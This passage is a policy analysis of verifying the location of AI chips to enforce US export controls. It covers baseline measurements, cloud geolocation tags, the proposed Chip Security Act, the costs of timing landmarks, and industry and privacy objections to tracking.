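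Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot detect undeclared chips. The trial could still test a baseline well if the red team controlled the equipment before enrolment. The team could then try to plant false first measurements, as a smuggler would, instead of only attacking a record that began with accurate ones.

### A location tag stored at set-up

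Cloud companies faced a simpler version of this problem more than a decade ago. Some customers needed their data to stay in a particular country, but the companies could move work between servers automatically. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Yeluri, Shetty and colleagues, 2015) described a trial system for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In this method, an administrator writes a location tag into the server's security chip during setup. The server can later report the tag, signed by the security chip, and the cloud's management software can keep sensitive work off any server whose tag is wrong or missing.

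The signature shows that the security chip holds this tag and that nobody altered the report in transit. It does not show that the tag was true when the administrator wrote it, or that it is still true. If somebody moves a server tagged "Germany" to another country and switches it on, the security chip will sign the same tag, so a verifier comparing the new report with the first will find a match. The comparison can reveal that somebody has rewritten the tag or replaced the security chip, but not that the server has moved.

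The method can work well if the customer trusts the cloud company. An honest company writes accurate tags and updates them when it moves servers, and the tags prevent its software from sending work to the wrong country by mistake. A smuggler, however, would leave the old tag in place after moving a server.

Google may have a similar advantage with its own AI chips. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks them across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The method is not public, but a company that tracks its own chips is both owner and verifier, so it has no reason to falsify the first record. Trust on first use therefore suits this situation much better than it suits export controls.

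Engineers are still working on proofs of location for cloud computing. In *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that criminals can steal software credentials and use them from forbidden places, and that internet addresses are easy to disguise. The document is an internet draft, a working proposal that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. Its five authors, from JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle and Aryaka, intended it to be informational, not a binding standard. The March 2026 version expired on 2 September.

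### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of location check. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

By 4 December 2026, the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to include the act in the package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the act had changed very little. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package, so the act was not law.

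The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's central test, that the mechanism "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism must do this as far as is practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a regular on-site audit. Avellar and Grunewald quote a narrower requirement, possibly from an earlier version, for mechanisms that "implement location verification".

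Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had reached forbidden users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A baseline would help here because an unexplained jump in a chip's delay could start an enquiry. It is less clear whether one jump would count as credible information. If it did, a single cable failure could oblige a maker to report thousands of honest owners. The Commerce Department would therefore need to say how much a maker should check before reporting.

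### Would the act allow a baseline check?

The definition is broad enough to include trust on first use, because it does not specify any technology and a baseline check can run in software. The reliability test is harder to meet, because the act covers whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, and a baseline alone cannot show that.

The case for a baseline would be much stronger if it were combined with a distance limit at enrolment. Keys and delay measurements already exist, so they should count as feasible. GPU fingerprints probably would not count, because researchers have tested them on only a few dozen chips.

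The Commerce Department could also meet the requirements in the committee's text without timing anything. According to Infobae, the acceptable methods include inspections and sworn statements by companies. Like a location tag, a sworn statement records only what the owner claims, but the owner can be prosecuted if it is false.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, as the alleged use of dummy servers illustrates. But "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them.

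The act's focus on exports may leave another gap. If makers installed the mechanism only on chips they sold abroad, smugglers could avoid it by claiming, as the Houston network allegedly did, that their chips would stay in the United States. Firmware that works the same way on every chip would close this gap, but domestic buyers would then have to accept it too.

The act would not allow the government to switch off a smuggled chip. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors it, told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a stricter law next year. Under that law, advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. These licences would resemble the execution leases that Rajaraman and colleagues propose.

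### What a timing system would cost

Avellar and Grunewald cite cost estimates from IAPS's 2024 paper of under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. For a million chips, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. The upper estimate is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for the 2027 financial year, although Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to run the landmarks.

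According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that a signalling system was the cheapest of the methods the act would allow. This is plausible because inspectors have to visit every site, while one landmark can check thousands of chips.

The estimates leave out most of the human work. Somebody has to investigate alarms and missed checks, approve new baselines and visit the sites that fail. Owners also have to install software and keep records. A baseline requires almost no extra measurement work, since the verifier only has to store numbers it has already collected, but it leads to more enquiries because it raises more false alarms than a distance limit.

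### Objections from chip companies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the act and called its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they said they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

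Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that country-level checks are unworkable. The objection that they are untested is stronger, because neither Nvidia nor the prototype's developers have published a test against an owner who was trying to cheat, and Lucid's trial has not yet produced one.

Trade groups also argue that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese chip makers, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Whether it would depends largely on what buyers would face without tracking. Since November 2026, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An American reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that honest customers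 there now face a new layer of checks, and that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. A buyer who could choose between a Chinese chip and an untracked American one might be less willing to accept tracking, but many buyers in these countries may no longer be able to get an untracked American chip.

### Privacy, security and sovereignty

Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a location check needs, including how hard each GPU is working, when it is idle and how much power it uses. These records could reveal a lot about a company's business. Nvidia replies that customers manage the data themselves, and that they can read the agent's source code or save a sample to see what it sends. A separate program for location would need to send only the chip's key, a signed reply and the time the reply took, although the results would still reveal where the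 company's chips were.

Customers have good privacy reasons to want control over the data, but in this design, the more control an owner has, the less a regulator can rely on the record. Open code has the same drawback, because an owner who can inspect the agent can also run an altered copy. The regulator should therefore trust only what the GPU has signed and the times the landmarks have measured themselves.

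Nvidia has resisted proposals to put tracking devices in its chips. "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," the company said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible "backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. A government that feared one would also worry about a kill switch, which could turn its chips off from abroad.

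Nvidia responds that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, backdoors or kill switches, and that Fleet Intelligence is separate software that can only read data. Outsiders can check part of this claim using the published code, which covers the agent but not the GPU's firmware. The risk of a kill switch is low with a check that only reports a location, but greater with Foster's licensing plan, under which a mistake or a political dispute could stop chips in a friendly country's data centres.

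A government may still object to a reporting system if it does not want an American company or agency to hold a list of its AI chips. The United States can make that list a condition of sale under export controls, but not in an agreement with China, where each side would have to accept the other's baselines. Lucid's design partly addresses the objection by having the parties agree beforehand which facts will leave a site, while the model, the training data and the customers' data stay inside. The two sides would also need landmarks that both could inspect and copies of the baselines that neither could alter alone.
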